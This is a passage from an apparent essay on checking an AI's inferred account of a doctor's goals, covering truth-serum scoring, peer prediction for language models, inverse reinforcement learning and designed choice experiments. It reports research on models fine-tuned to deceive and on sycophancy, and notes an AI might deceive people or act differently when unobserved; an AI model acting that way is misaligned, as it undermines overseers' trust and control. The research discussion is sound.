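where x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, yⱼ is this person's own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The first term is the information score, which depends on the answer she gave. The second is the prediction score. It is zero if her predictions were exactly right and negative otherwise.

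Suppose 30% of doctors say they want status, and everyone predicted 20%. Those who said "yes" get an information score of ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.41. Those who said "no" get ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −0.13, because "no" was less common than predicted. With α set to 1, everyone also loses about 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction.

Honest answers can be expected to score better because people use themselves as evidence about others. Suppose doctors think it equally likely that 10% or 50% of their profession wants status. A doctor who wants it treats her own desire as evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, she expects 43% to want it, whereas a doctor who doesn't want it expects 24%. The doctor who wants status therefore thinks the crowd will underestimate how common her answer is. If everyone else is honest, she can expect an information score of about 0.20 for an honest "yes" and −0.19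 for a false "no", while the doctor who doesn't want status can expect 0.03 for an honest "no" and −0.45 for a false "yes". The scores favor honesty even if nobody knows the true percentage.

The guarantee holds only in large groups whose members share the same initial beliefs about how answers are distributed. Even then, honesty is guaranteed to be each person's best strategy only if the others are honest too. The reward must also outweigh whatever a person gains by lying. A few pounds won't persuade a doctor to admit that she wants status if she fears that her hospital will read her answer. And a hospital can't apply the method directly to Mara's own list, because the method needs many people who each answer the same question about themselves.

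Even when all the conditions are met, the scoring rewards people for reporting what they believe. A doctor who has hidden her wish for status from herself believes she doesn't want it, so "no" is her honest answer and the one she expects to score highest. In the choice-blindness experiments, some people sincerely defended choices they had never made, and rewarding them for honesty would have given them no reason to answer differently. The truth serum could therefore help with social desirability but not with self-deception.

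A related method can pick up knowledge that only a minority has. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. For example, many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also know that others get it wrong, so they predict that few people will answer Harrisburg, and more people give that answer than predicted. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists applications to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

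The hospital could use this method on Mara's colleagues. If 40% of them say she wants respect, but on average they predicted that only 25% would, a few perceptive people may have noticed something the rest missed. But cynics who think every doctor is after status, and who consider the rest of the staff naive, would produce the same figures. The hospital can't look up what Mara wants to find out whether the minority was informed or merely confident, as anyone can with the capital of Pennsylvania.

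### Peer prediction for language models

The Bayesian truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score people's answers against each other instead of against an answer key. Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models. This matters in Mara's case because we want the AI to report honestly on her goals.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores one model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer. If the expert gives the other model's answer a probability of 0.2 beforehand and 0.5 after reading the first model's answer, the first model scores ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.92. An informative answer should improve the expert's predictions because it gives the expert information about the world, and so about what other models will say, while a misleading answer should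 make those predictions worse.

Researchers tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, using the known answers only to check the results. They fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert in this experiment had only 135 million parameters. When they instead asked a model to judge answers directly, it did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. They suggest that a weak expert works well because it can't solve the problem alone and has to rely on the other model's answer, so a misleading answer is penalized more heavily.

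Results varied widely by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in scientific subjects because models start with more similar beliefs there. These figures are discouraging because claims about what a person ultimately wants seem closer to the humanities than to mathematics. The method can also fail when many of the models are deceptive. In one experiment with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the models were deceptive, although the method held up better with a weaker expert.

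Mytsyk and colleagues use the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They sample 64 responses from one model to the same question and treat them as a crowd. Each response contains an answer and a prediction, and training reinforces the responses with the best truth-serum scores. Training did not rely on known correct answers. On a true/false test, the share of answers that changed when the user voiced an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The improvement disappeared when they removed the prediction score.

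A model trained like this might be less inclined to drop "to be respected by colleagues" the moment Mara objects, which would make her agreement with its later reports somewhat more informative. However, Mytsyk and colleagues note that the scoring targets the model's own belief, which may differ from the correct answer. Accuracy improved on their test because the model mostly knew the facts and had been suppressing them. An AI that has misread Mara would become less likely to correct its mistake when she objects. They also note that if all the responses give the user's view with full confidence, every response scores zero, so training doesn't move the model away from that view.

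Peer prediction also can't distinguish truthful answers from a consistent relabelling of them. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves that, under its scoring rule, truthful answers do at least as well as any others, but relabelled answers can do equally well. If every model said "true" for "false" and vice versa, their answers would predict each other just as accurately. Mytsyk and colleagues find the same for yes-or-no questions under the truth serum, but argue that a model that starts by answering normally is unlikely to end up inverting all its answers. A milder relabelling could happen with goals. If people habitually describe a wish for respect as "wanting to make a contribution", their answers will be consistent and predict each other well, but the scores won't show what the phrase stands for.

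### Modelling what the rater believes

A rater who knows her own goals can still give misleading feedback if she misunderstands what she is rating. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback by modelling what the rater believed. If the model correctly shows that she thought the hand was holding the ball, the AI can infer that she wants the ball grasped, even though she approved of something else.

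In their model, a person judges an outcome by its features. Each feature has a weight, which is how much she likes it. Her rating is the sum of each feature's weight multiplied by how strongly she believes that feature is present. The AI is given her ratings and beliefs and must infer the weights.

One of their examples is a child called Alice, who rates four stories. The features that matter to children are assumed to be rule-breaking (r), non-linear storytelling (n), scariness (s) and moral lessons (m). Her ratings give four equations:

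- r + m = −3
- n + m = 1
- s + m = 0
- 3n + 2m = 4

Multiplying the second equation by three and subtracting the fourth gives m = −1, and it follows that n = 2, s = 1 and r = −2. Alice likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes moral lessons and rule-breaking. The AI has recovered these preferences exactly without asking her what she likes.

In another example, a programmer rates four pieces of code. She cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. One piece is valid but contains a vulnerability that she doesn't notice, and the other three contain none. How much she cares about vulnerabilities therefore doesn't affect her ratings, which fit a reward function that treats vulnerabilities as desirable just as well as one that treats them as disastrous.

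If the AI knows what she missed, it can at least recognize that it can't infer from her rating how much she minds vulnerabilities. If it wrongly assumed that she had seen the vulnerability, it would conclude from her unchanged rating that she doesn't mind them. If she also rates code whose vulnerability she does notice, the AI can work out how much weight she gives vulnerabilities, even though she is still mistaken about the earlier piece. In general, Lang and Forré prove that the AI can recover the reward function if her beliefs about the examples, in combination, cover all the mixtures of features that can actually occur.

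This would help with some of Mara's feedback. Suppose she approves a rota because she mistakenly thinks it leaves her Sundays free. An AI that knows about her mistake can count her approval as evidence that she values time with her family. If it didn't know, it might infer that she likes working Sundays.

It would not help with her denial about respect. Lang and Forré acknowledge that people may lack full access to their own reward function, but assume that ratings reflect that function accurately. If Mara marks down a plan because admitting that she likes it would be embarrassing, their calculation would give respect too low a weight. Adding a term for embarrassment wouldn't solve this by itself, because her ratings would then depend on the value of respect minus the embarrassment, and many pairs of numbers have the same difference.

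The AI also needs a model of the features Mara thinks in and what she believes about each example. Lang and Forré show that this model doesn't have to be exact if it can represent everything the true one could and the feedback still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI systems, but their work is theoretical and they describe this suggestion as preliminary. If the hospital used such a model to check an AI's report on Mara, it would be relying on one AI's account of her beliefs to test another AI's account of her goals, and both accounts might contain the same mistakes.

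### Are people right about their values by definition?

Sophie Bridgers and colleagues argue that a capable AI can only partly replace people in addressing these difficulties, because humans are by definition the source of information about human values. They distinguish this role from what they call empirical accuracy. People who are rushed, uninformed or poorly motivated can misstate their values or misjudge what those values imply. But a value counts as human only if humans hold it, and an action that nobody would endorse even under the best conditions doesn't accord with human values, however sophisticated the AI's reasons for it. They conclude that human input remains necessary to confirm alignment, though it should go beyond quick ratings and include expert judgment, careful deliberation and help from AI.

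In the comments, a critic agreed that humans are the source of the information but disputed what follows from that. People answer differently in different contexts, and they sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them later. Their conclusions also depend on arbitrary things, such as what they happened to read or how someone framed an argument. The critic doubted that better conditions would produce a single accurate answer, and thought an AI should learn a notion of human values that allows for people's inconsistency. He also didn't think a committee would have to meet to review an AI's proposals. The committee is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict and, if the prediction is accurate, use that instead. He added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

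Bridgers and colleagues replied by asking how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. Someone has to compare them with what people say, and because values change, the comparison has to be repeated. They also warned that an AI that predicted people perfectly might still deceive them, and might behave differently once it detected that nobody was checking.

Their reply makes a convincing case for some human input, but it doesn't show that every decision requires a meeting. The hospital could have an AI predict a panel's verdicts on a thousand proposals, then convene the panel for fifty of them, chosen at random after the AI had recorded its predictions. If the AI predicted 48 of the fifty verdicts correctly, the hospital would have good reason to trust its other predictions, at least for similar proposals.

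The definitional argument gives less reason to believe any particular answer. Unless the standard is what Mara endorses now, she could be wrong about her own goals even if she is the only source of evidence about them, just as a patient provides every blood sample but can misjudge what is wrong with him. The fifty panel meetings have the same limitation. They test whether the AI can predict the panel, so if the panel's members share a bias, an accurate AI will predict the biased verdict.

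## Can the hypothesis be checked against what people do?

The panel meetings test whether an AI can predict what people say, but the hospital could also test the AI's list of Mara's goals against what she does. If she wants respect, closeness to her family and the other things on the list in certain proportions, she should make some choices more often than others, which the hospital can check using the rota and her calendar. This test doesn't depend on her opinion of the list, but it does require an assumption about how her goals lead to her choices.

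### From choices to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a program learns by trial and error how to earn a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field and a branch of economics that independently developed much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24% with the result. A reward function can still rank routes in an unfamiliar place, where a program that only copied travellers would be less useful.

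People don't always take the best option, so the method needs an error model, which is an assumption about how their choices depart from what would serve their goals. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a) ÷ σ) ÷ Σ_b exp(Q(s,b) ÷ σ)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, counting the immediate reward and the rewards the person expects later. The sum runs over all available actions b, and σ is the amount of noise. When σ is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the best action, and when it is very large, she picks almost at random.

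Suppose Mara stays late at work on eight evenings out of ten. She is four times as likely to stay as to leave, so the difference in value divided by σ is ln 4, or about 1.39. If σ is 1, staying is worth 1.39 more to her than going home, and if σ is 2, it is worth 2.77 more. We can't tell from her choices which is right, but this doesn't matter because doubling both σ and the difference in value doesn't change how likely she is to stay.

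The two evenings when she goes home are harder to interpret. Many machine learning researchers read the formula as describing someone who makes random mistakes, which would make those evenings lapses. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula for someone who always chooses what is best for her, partly for reasons observers can't see. On that reading, she had a reason to leave, such as her son's concert. The formula predicts eight late evenings in ten under either reading.

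To test a goal hypothesis, the hospital can fit the weights and the noise to some of Mara's evenings and then predict others. Suppose one hypothesis gives her an 80% chance of staying on any evening, a rival gives her 30%, and she stays on 15 of the next 20. This record is (0.8 ÷ 0.3)¹⁵ × (0.2 ÷ 0.7)⁵, or about 4,700, times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the rival. But it counts against the rival's goals only if the rival's error model stays the same. The rival's defenders could say that Mara finds it hard to refuse requests, adjust the error model to allow for this, and predict 80% as well.

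### When a means looks like an end

Behaviour leaves some questions open even if Boltzmann rationality is exactly right. Rawat and Rust give a trivial example, a reward function that scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it. It fits any behaviour perfectly and explains nothing. More generally, if a reward function r fits, so does

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ h(s′) P(s′ | s,a) − h(s)

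where β is how much the person values the next period relative to this one, the sum runs over the situations s′ that might follow, and h gives each situation any number we like. The new function pays a bonus for reaching a situation and takes it back when the person moves on. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the limit as a theorem: behaviour alone determines a reward function only up to a choice of h.

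Inferring goals from behaviour can mistake a means for an end. Suppose the correct hypothesis is that Mara values a prompt scan for her patient at 10 and a senior consultant's good opinion at 0, but winning his good opinion always gets the patient a prompt scan. A second hypothesis is that she values his good opinion at 6 and the scan at 4. If we ignore discounting, cultivating him is worth 10 to her on both hypotheses, so they predict the same behaviour. Then the hospital installs software that books scans by medical need. The first hypothesis now predicts that she will stop cultivating him, while the second predicts that she will continue.

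Watching Mara before and after the change would therefore help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to determine the reward function, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. But this still relies on knowing how her goals lead to her choices.

### A complete record of what Mara would do

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolates that problem by imagining that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The remaining task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

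Mara's table would cover every evening she could face, including evenings at hospitals that don't exist. It would also contain her answer to every question about her goals, however phrased. Those answers wouldn't settle what her goals are, because they are behaviour too, and we would still have to decide which to believe. The table would include both her denial that she wants respect and her week of brooding after a colleague criticised her, but nothing in it would mark either as a mistake.

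Christiano argues that accuracy, the usual measure of a better model in most of machine learning, doesn't help here, because a perfectly accurate model of Mara would just do what Mara does. An AI meant to serve her goals better than she can must depart from her behaviour where she goes wrong and follow it where she doesn't. It needs an error model to distinguish these cases, but two error models can make identical predictions about her behaviour and still differ on whether each of her late evenings was a mistake.

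Cognitive science might supply the right error model, but Christiano thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. People aren't rational agents with random noise added. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, he suspects it is something like reproductive success, which isn't what we were asking about.

He does think the method works in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Driving from one place to another is such a domain, which fits the Google Maps results. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company, and a claim about what Mara ultimately wants is at least as broad.

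### Three ways to explain a late evening

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person with two parts. One is a reward function R, which contains her goals. The other is a planner p, which takes a reward function and produces behaviour, and so contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy π is the complete table of what she does, and it is the planner's output:

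p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. It is like learning that two numbers add up to 10 and having to say what they are. Several pairs would make Mara stay late:

| What Mara wants | How she chooses | What an AI that believed this would do |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues' respect | She picks whatever earns it best | Find her more visible work |
| Time with her family | She keeps underestimating how long the last job will take | Get her out of the building by five |
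| Her colleagues' contempt | She always picks what serves her goal worst | Ruin her reputation |

The third Mara is perfectly anti-rational. She is absurd, but she behaves exactly like the first, because reversing both the goals and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward function is. Mara's behaviour is therefore compatible with a wish to collect stamps, if that wish has no effect on her planner's output.

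An AI can't choose a plan that is sure to do tolerably well under every hypothesis. Suppose it plans a week for Mara. Under some reward function R, the best possible week scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the AI's plan scores 70, so it falls 30 short of the best. If her true reward function is −R, the best week is the one that scores 0 under R, and the AI's plan falls 70 short. The two shortfalls always add up to 100, so at least one must be 50 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, which they take from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half of the worst possible, and without assumptions about the planner, observation can't rule out that function.

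More observation doesn't help either. The proof already assumes the AI knows exactly what Mara would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing new from the two environments that settled the question about the consultant.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

When many theories fit the same data, scientists favour simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't eliminate planners that ignore their goals or reliably do the opposite of what those goals require, even though it seems that it should.

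They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any planner and reward function that together produce Mara's policy must take about as long to write down as the policy itself, since running the planner on the reward function generates the policy. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

- a planner that follows the table whatever the goals are, with a reward of zero for everything
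- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the table says and 0 for anything else
- the same pair with both parts reversed

Each needs the table and a few extra symbols. A sensible account of Mara also needs the table's information, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it needs much more, because it has to specify where she goes wrong and by how much. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person.

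Suppose the shortest program for Mara's policy is a million bits long, an absurd pair adds 50 bits, and the sensible pair adds 1,050. The standard simplicity rule halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so the sensible pair starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than the absurd one. No observation can change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

Banning the three absurd pairs by name wouldn't be enough, because others would remain, such as one whose planner ignores its goals in half of all situations and takes immediate rewards in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

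"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that inferring goals requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake and which goals are likely. One example is the assumption that Mara would rather be at home with her son than filling in forms at nine at night. This may well be true, but no record of her evenings could establish it without a similar assumption.

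### Does the argument prove too much?

Every kind of learning faces infinitely many hypotheses that fit the data, and learning works anyway because good learners penalise complexity. This is a good reply to people who say that AIs will never learn human values because there are too many possible values, but not to Armstrong and Mindermann, who apply a complexity penalty and show that it favours the wrong pairs.

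A sharper reply compares goals with physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. They could instead propose a "law" stating that exactly these events happen, with no initial conditions. This is as degenerate as a planner that follows a table, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The real laws may give the shortest description of the events. Similarly, the shortest program for Mara's behaviour might combine her real goals with her real way of pursuing them, in which case the sensible pair would be the simplest after all.

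This shows a gap in the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are simple, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex. Their evidence is that biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to derive goals from behaviour. All of this could be true even if the sensible pair were the shortest description of Mara, since her behaviour is intricate too.

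The reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture. If the sensible pair is the simplest, reversing it adds only a couple of minus signs. If those take three bits, the simplicity rule makes the reversed pair, in which Mara wants the opposite of everything she appears to want, one-eighth as likely as the sensible one. A physicist could reverse two parts of a theory in the same way without changing its predictions, because she uses the parts together and the reversals cancel. But an AI that serves Mara uses only her goals and replaces her planner, which contains her mistakes, with its own. If the goals are reversed, the AI will work toward the opposite of what she wants.

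The shortest description of Mara also might not have two parts. A detailed theory of her brain might have dozens of interacting components, and someone would have to decide which of them the AI should serve and which it should improve on.

### Learning the assumptions from text

People guess each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, since their proof applies to humans as well as machines. Much human writing depends on these assumptions, and language models learn from it. Suppose a world chess champion makes a weak move. A language model will normally describe the move as a blunder if he is playing a computer for a large prize, but as a possible act of kindness if he is playing his small daughter. The moves alone don't support either conclusion, so the model's answers depend on what people generally believe about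 prizes and daughters.

This answers the theorem, which shows only that the assumptions must come from somewhere other than observed behaviour. A language model would never seriously propose that Mara wants contempt and is very bad at getting it. If neural networks also generalise about values in roughly the way people do, as some researchers expect, the assumptions might extend sensibly to new cases. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between networks.

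Borrowed assumptions have a serious weakness as a check on the AI's list. Nisbett and Wilson found that people share plausible but false theories about what influences them. An AI that learned its error model from what people write could confidently make the same mistakes. It might conclude that Mara presents at meetings because teaching helps patients, since people say that about doctors.

The assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's judgments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. If some writers treat long hours as devotion and others treat them as a failure to set limits, a model could use either view to classify Mara's late evenings as mistakes or not.

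A language model would be better used to make the assumptions visible. It could label each of fifty late evenings with whether staying counts as a mistake and why. Mara and her colleagues could correct the labels that rest on wrong facts, and the hospital could repeat the inference under several sets of assumptions. If respect stays on the list under every set, the result doesn't depend on which of those sets is chosen. If respect disappears whenever long hours count as a failing, the dispute is about whether working long hours is a failing.

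### Inferring some goals from others

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that people care about many things they have never had a chance to act on. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, given other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI could make the same kind of inference, because many of a person's values follow from her more basic values and her beliefs about what leads to what.

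In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and each impact is the difference that o makes, in her view, to the expected value of some further outcome x. His main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth −10 − (−30), or 20, even if she places no value on vaccination itself. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

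The formula suggests a test of whether respect is one of Mara's ends. Suppose her choices imply that she values a consultant's respect at 20. She values a prompt scan at 100 and believes that his respect raises the chance of one from 50% to 62%. That increase accounts for 12 of the 20 and leaves 8, which might be what respect is worth to her for its own sake. A preference ranking, which leaves out a person's reasons, couldn't support this calculation.

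But the remaining 8 has other possible explanations. Mara may cultivate the consultant out of habit, or she may act on a more hopeful estimate of his influence than the one she gives when asked. To read the 8 as a terminal goal, we have to assume that she pursues her ends efficiently given her stated beliefs, which is an assumption about her planner. De Font-Reaulx assumes that people are instrumentally rational, and he offers his method as a way to extend what an AI already knows about someone's values. The method makes a hypothesis easier to test because one claim about Mara's ends has consequences for many of her other values, but if that claim is wrong, the error will spread to all of them.

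He also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs. His example is a person who values smoking only because he thinks it has negligible effects on his health. An AI could serve what the smoker wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts, and it can't learn which to serve by observing him more closely.

### How accurate does the error model have to be?

If the hospital has to assume an error model, it will get some of the details wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how badly such mistakes distort the inferred reward, and proved one alarming result and one reassuring one.

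When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, even a tiny error in the model of a person can leave the inferred reward function very far from the true one. This is possible whatever data we have collected and however small an error we allow. The proof constructs a person who is peculiarly attracted to exactly the actions in the data and behaves as the model expects everywhere else. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because real biases aren't tailored to the actions an observer happened to record.

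The reassuring result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate has improved. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the assumed and the actual behaviour, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 4 and D is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.05, and halving D halves that limit. So if the condition holds, work on better error models pays off steadily. It can fail in quite ordinary cases, though. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best choice when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

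The researchers tested how errors in an AI's model of people affect its estimates of their goals. They used simple grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The simulated players were short-sighted, overconfident about their control, or still learning. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. The AI had to infer the position of the pad from how this program flew. At first it assumed that the pilot was nearly perfect. As the researchers shifted that assumption towards how people fly, the AI's estimates of the pad's position improved, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

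These results are encouraging for tasks like landing a spacecraft, but they don't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. Hong and colleagues assume that the data and the correct error model together determine a single reward function. Calculating D also requires knowing the person's true goals, because D compares the assumed model with how she acts given those goals. In Lunar Lander, the researchers knew where the pad was. But suppose the AI assumes that Mara competently pursues respect, when in fact she wants to be at home and keeps misjudging her time. It could predict every evening correctly and still have a badly wrong error model. One response is to estimate error models from people whose goals the experimenter already knows, and hope that Mara makes the same errors.

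Error models may also have to change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning how to act well. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Mara may have stayed late in her first year because she hadn't yet learned to do the paperwork quickly, and an AI that assumed her skill was constant might interpret those evenings as devotion to her work.

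### What behaviour can still rule out

Behaviour tests a hypothesis about people's goals together with a model of the errors people make in pursuing them, so the AI should have to state both before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise, anyone defending the hypothesis can excuse each failed prediction by inventing a new kind of mistake. If the error model is fixed in advance, behaviour can be decisive evidence against the proposed goals.

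The last item on Mara's list is avoiding boredom. Suppose that over a year her colleagues offered 40 times to swap an unusual case for one of her routine ones, and she accepted three times. If novelty were worth 1 to her each time, σ were also 1, and the cases were otherwise equally appealing, she would have accepted about 73% of the offers. The chance of three or fewer acceptances would be less than one in a quadrillion. The AI must give novelty a much lower weight, find a drawback to swapping that it had missed, or propose a different error model.

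A different error model also changes what we should expect Mara to do elsewhere. If she turned down the swaps because she sticks to routines, she should stick to them in other parts of her life. If she readily changes her shifts, her route to work and her holiday plans, the explanation works only if she sticks to routines just when someone offers her an interesting case. The theorem allows this because it allows any planner, but reviewers who expect a person's biases to be fairly consistent can reject it. Their expectation is a normative assumption, but a much less controversial one than a view about whether Mara wants respect.

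In practice, behaviour can rule out goals that don't fit it under any error model a sensible reviewer would accept. It is most useful for narrow claims, such as which route Mara prefers to drive, because the acceptable error models for those differ little. It can also show that a list of her goals has the wrong weights or omits something she regularly makes sacrifices for. It can't rule out the hypothesis that Mara wants contempt. We reject that hypothesis because we assume that people aren't perfectly anti-rational.

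Mara may stay late because she wants respect, or because she wants to be at home but misjudges how long the last job will take. Reviewers would accept either error model, so both hypotheses remain. To tell them apart, someone could warn her at five o'clock that the job will take three hours. We would expect her to leave if she wants to be at home, but to stay whenever colleagues would notice if she wants respect. Her ordinary evenings may never include such a warning, so someone would have to arrange one.

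## Can choices be designed that tell rival hypotheses apart?

Warning Mara at five o'clock that a job will take three hours is a small experiment on her. The same method works for other disputes about her goals. When two hypotheses fit her past behaviour equally well, an experimenter can find a situation in which they predict different choices, write down both predictions, then arrange the situation and see what she does.

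### Two shifts

Nearly everything Mara does for patients happens in front of colleagues, so her record fits the hypothesis that she wants their respect for its own sake about as well as the hypothesis that she only wants to help patients. The hospital could offer her a choice of two extra shifts. On one, she would work on a ward where senior colleagues would see her. On the other, she would work alone through a backlog of test results, and nobody in her department would ever know she had done it. Both shifts would last four hours, pay the same and help patients about as much. The hospital's software now books scans by medical need, so a consultant's good opinion of Mara no longer helps her get patients scanned promptly.

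The AI records its predictions first. If Mara wants respect, it expects her to take the visible shift 80% of the time. If she only wants to help patients, she has no reason to favour either shift, so it expects 50%. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(respect | visible) = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

If she takes the hidden shift, the probability that she wants respect falls to 29%. One choice is weak evidence either way, so the hospital should repeat the offer. If she chose the visible shift eight times out of ten, the probability would rise to 87%, because that result is about 6.9 times as probable if she wants respect as it is under the rival hypothesis, or (0.8 ÷ 0.5)⁸ × (0.2 ÷ 0.5)². Choosing it five times out of ten would lower the probability to 10%.

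The hospital can learn more from each offer by making the hidden shift somewhat more useful to patients. A doctor who only wants to help them should then take it, say, 90% of the time, while a doctor who wants respect might still take the visible shift 70% of the time. If the doctor takes the visible shift once, the probability that they want respect rises from 50% to 88%. If they take the hidden shift instead, it falls to 25%. Statisticians value an experiment by the information they expect it to provide. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) cites a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley for this principle. The expected information is about 0.30 bits from each offer of the unequal shifts and about 0.07 bits from each offer of the equal ones. One bit would completely settle a fifty-fifty question.

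These percentages are invented, and the hospital would need a source for real ones. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024) get theirs from a language model. They prompt it to role-play a person with a given goal, then use the probability it assigns to what the user said. They also include an "Unspecified Goal" as a candidate, for which the model plays a person with no stated goal. When this candidate fits best, the system proposes new goals. Mara's test could use a similar third candidate, since both hypotheses about her may be wrong. But a language model also played the users in these experiments, so the results don't show how well such probabilities match real people.

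Even with good probabilities, Mara could prefer the visible shift for reasons other than respect. She may like company, or prefer treating patients to reading results. Repeating the offer wouldn't reveal this, because the same reason would affect all ten choices. The hospital can rule out both explanations by making the shifts identical, with four hours of reading test results on each, and circulating her name with only one set.

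Other explanations would remain:

- Signed results may be safer for patients, because a doctor with a question knows whom to ask. A doctor who only wants to help patients would then choose the signed shift too.
- Mara may want a reputation because it leads to promotion, and promotion would let her improve the ward.
- She may not believe that the unsigned shift is really anonymous.
- She has read the AI's list and rejected respect. If she guesses the purpose of the offer, she may take the unsigned shift to prove her point.

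The hospital could address the safety problem by putting a contact number on every batch of results. It could make the purpose of the offers harder to guess by getting her general consent to such tests in advance and mixing the offers with ordinary rota requests. The promotion explanation is harder to rule out because, if it is true, she wants respect as a means to something else.

### Do language models follow the value or the surface feature?

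The AI that wrote Mara's list had only her ordinary record, in which helpful work and visible work nearly always went together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models infer from records like this. In its example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to work in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that she wants explanations or that she wants family doctors. If it wrongly concludes that she wants family doctors, it may steer her away from a specialist who explains things well.

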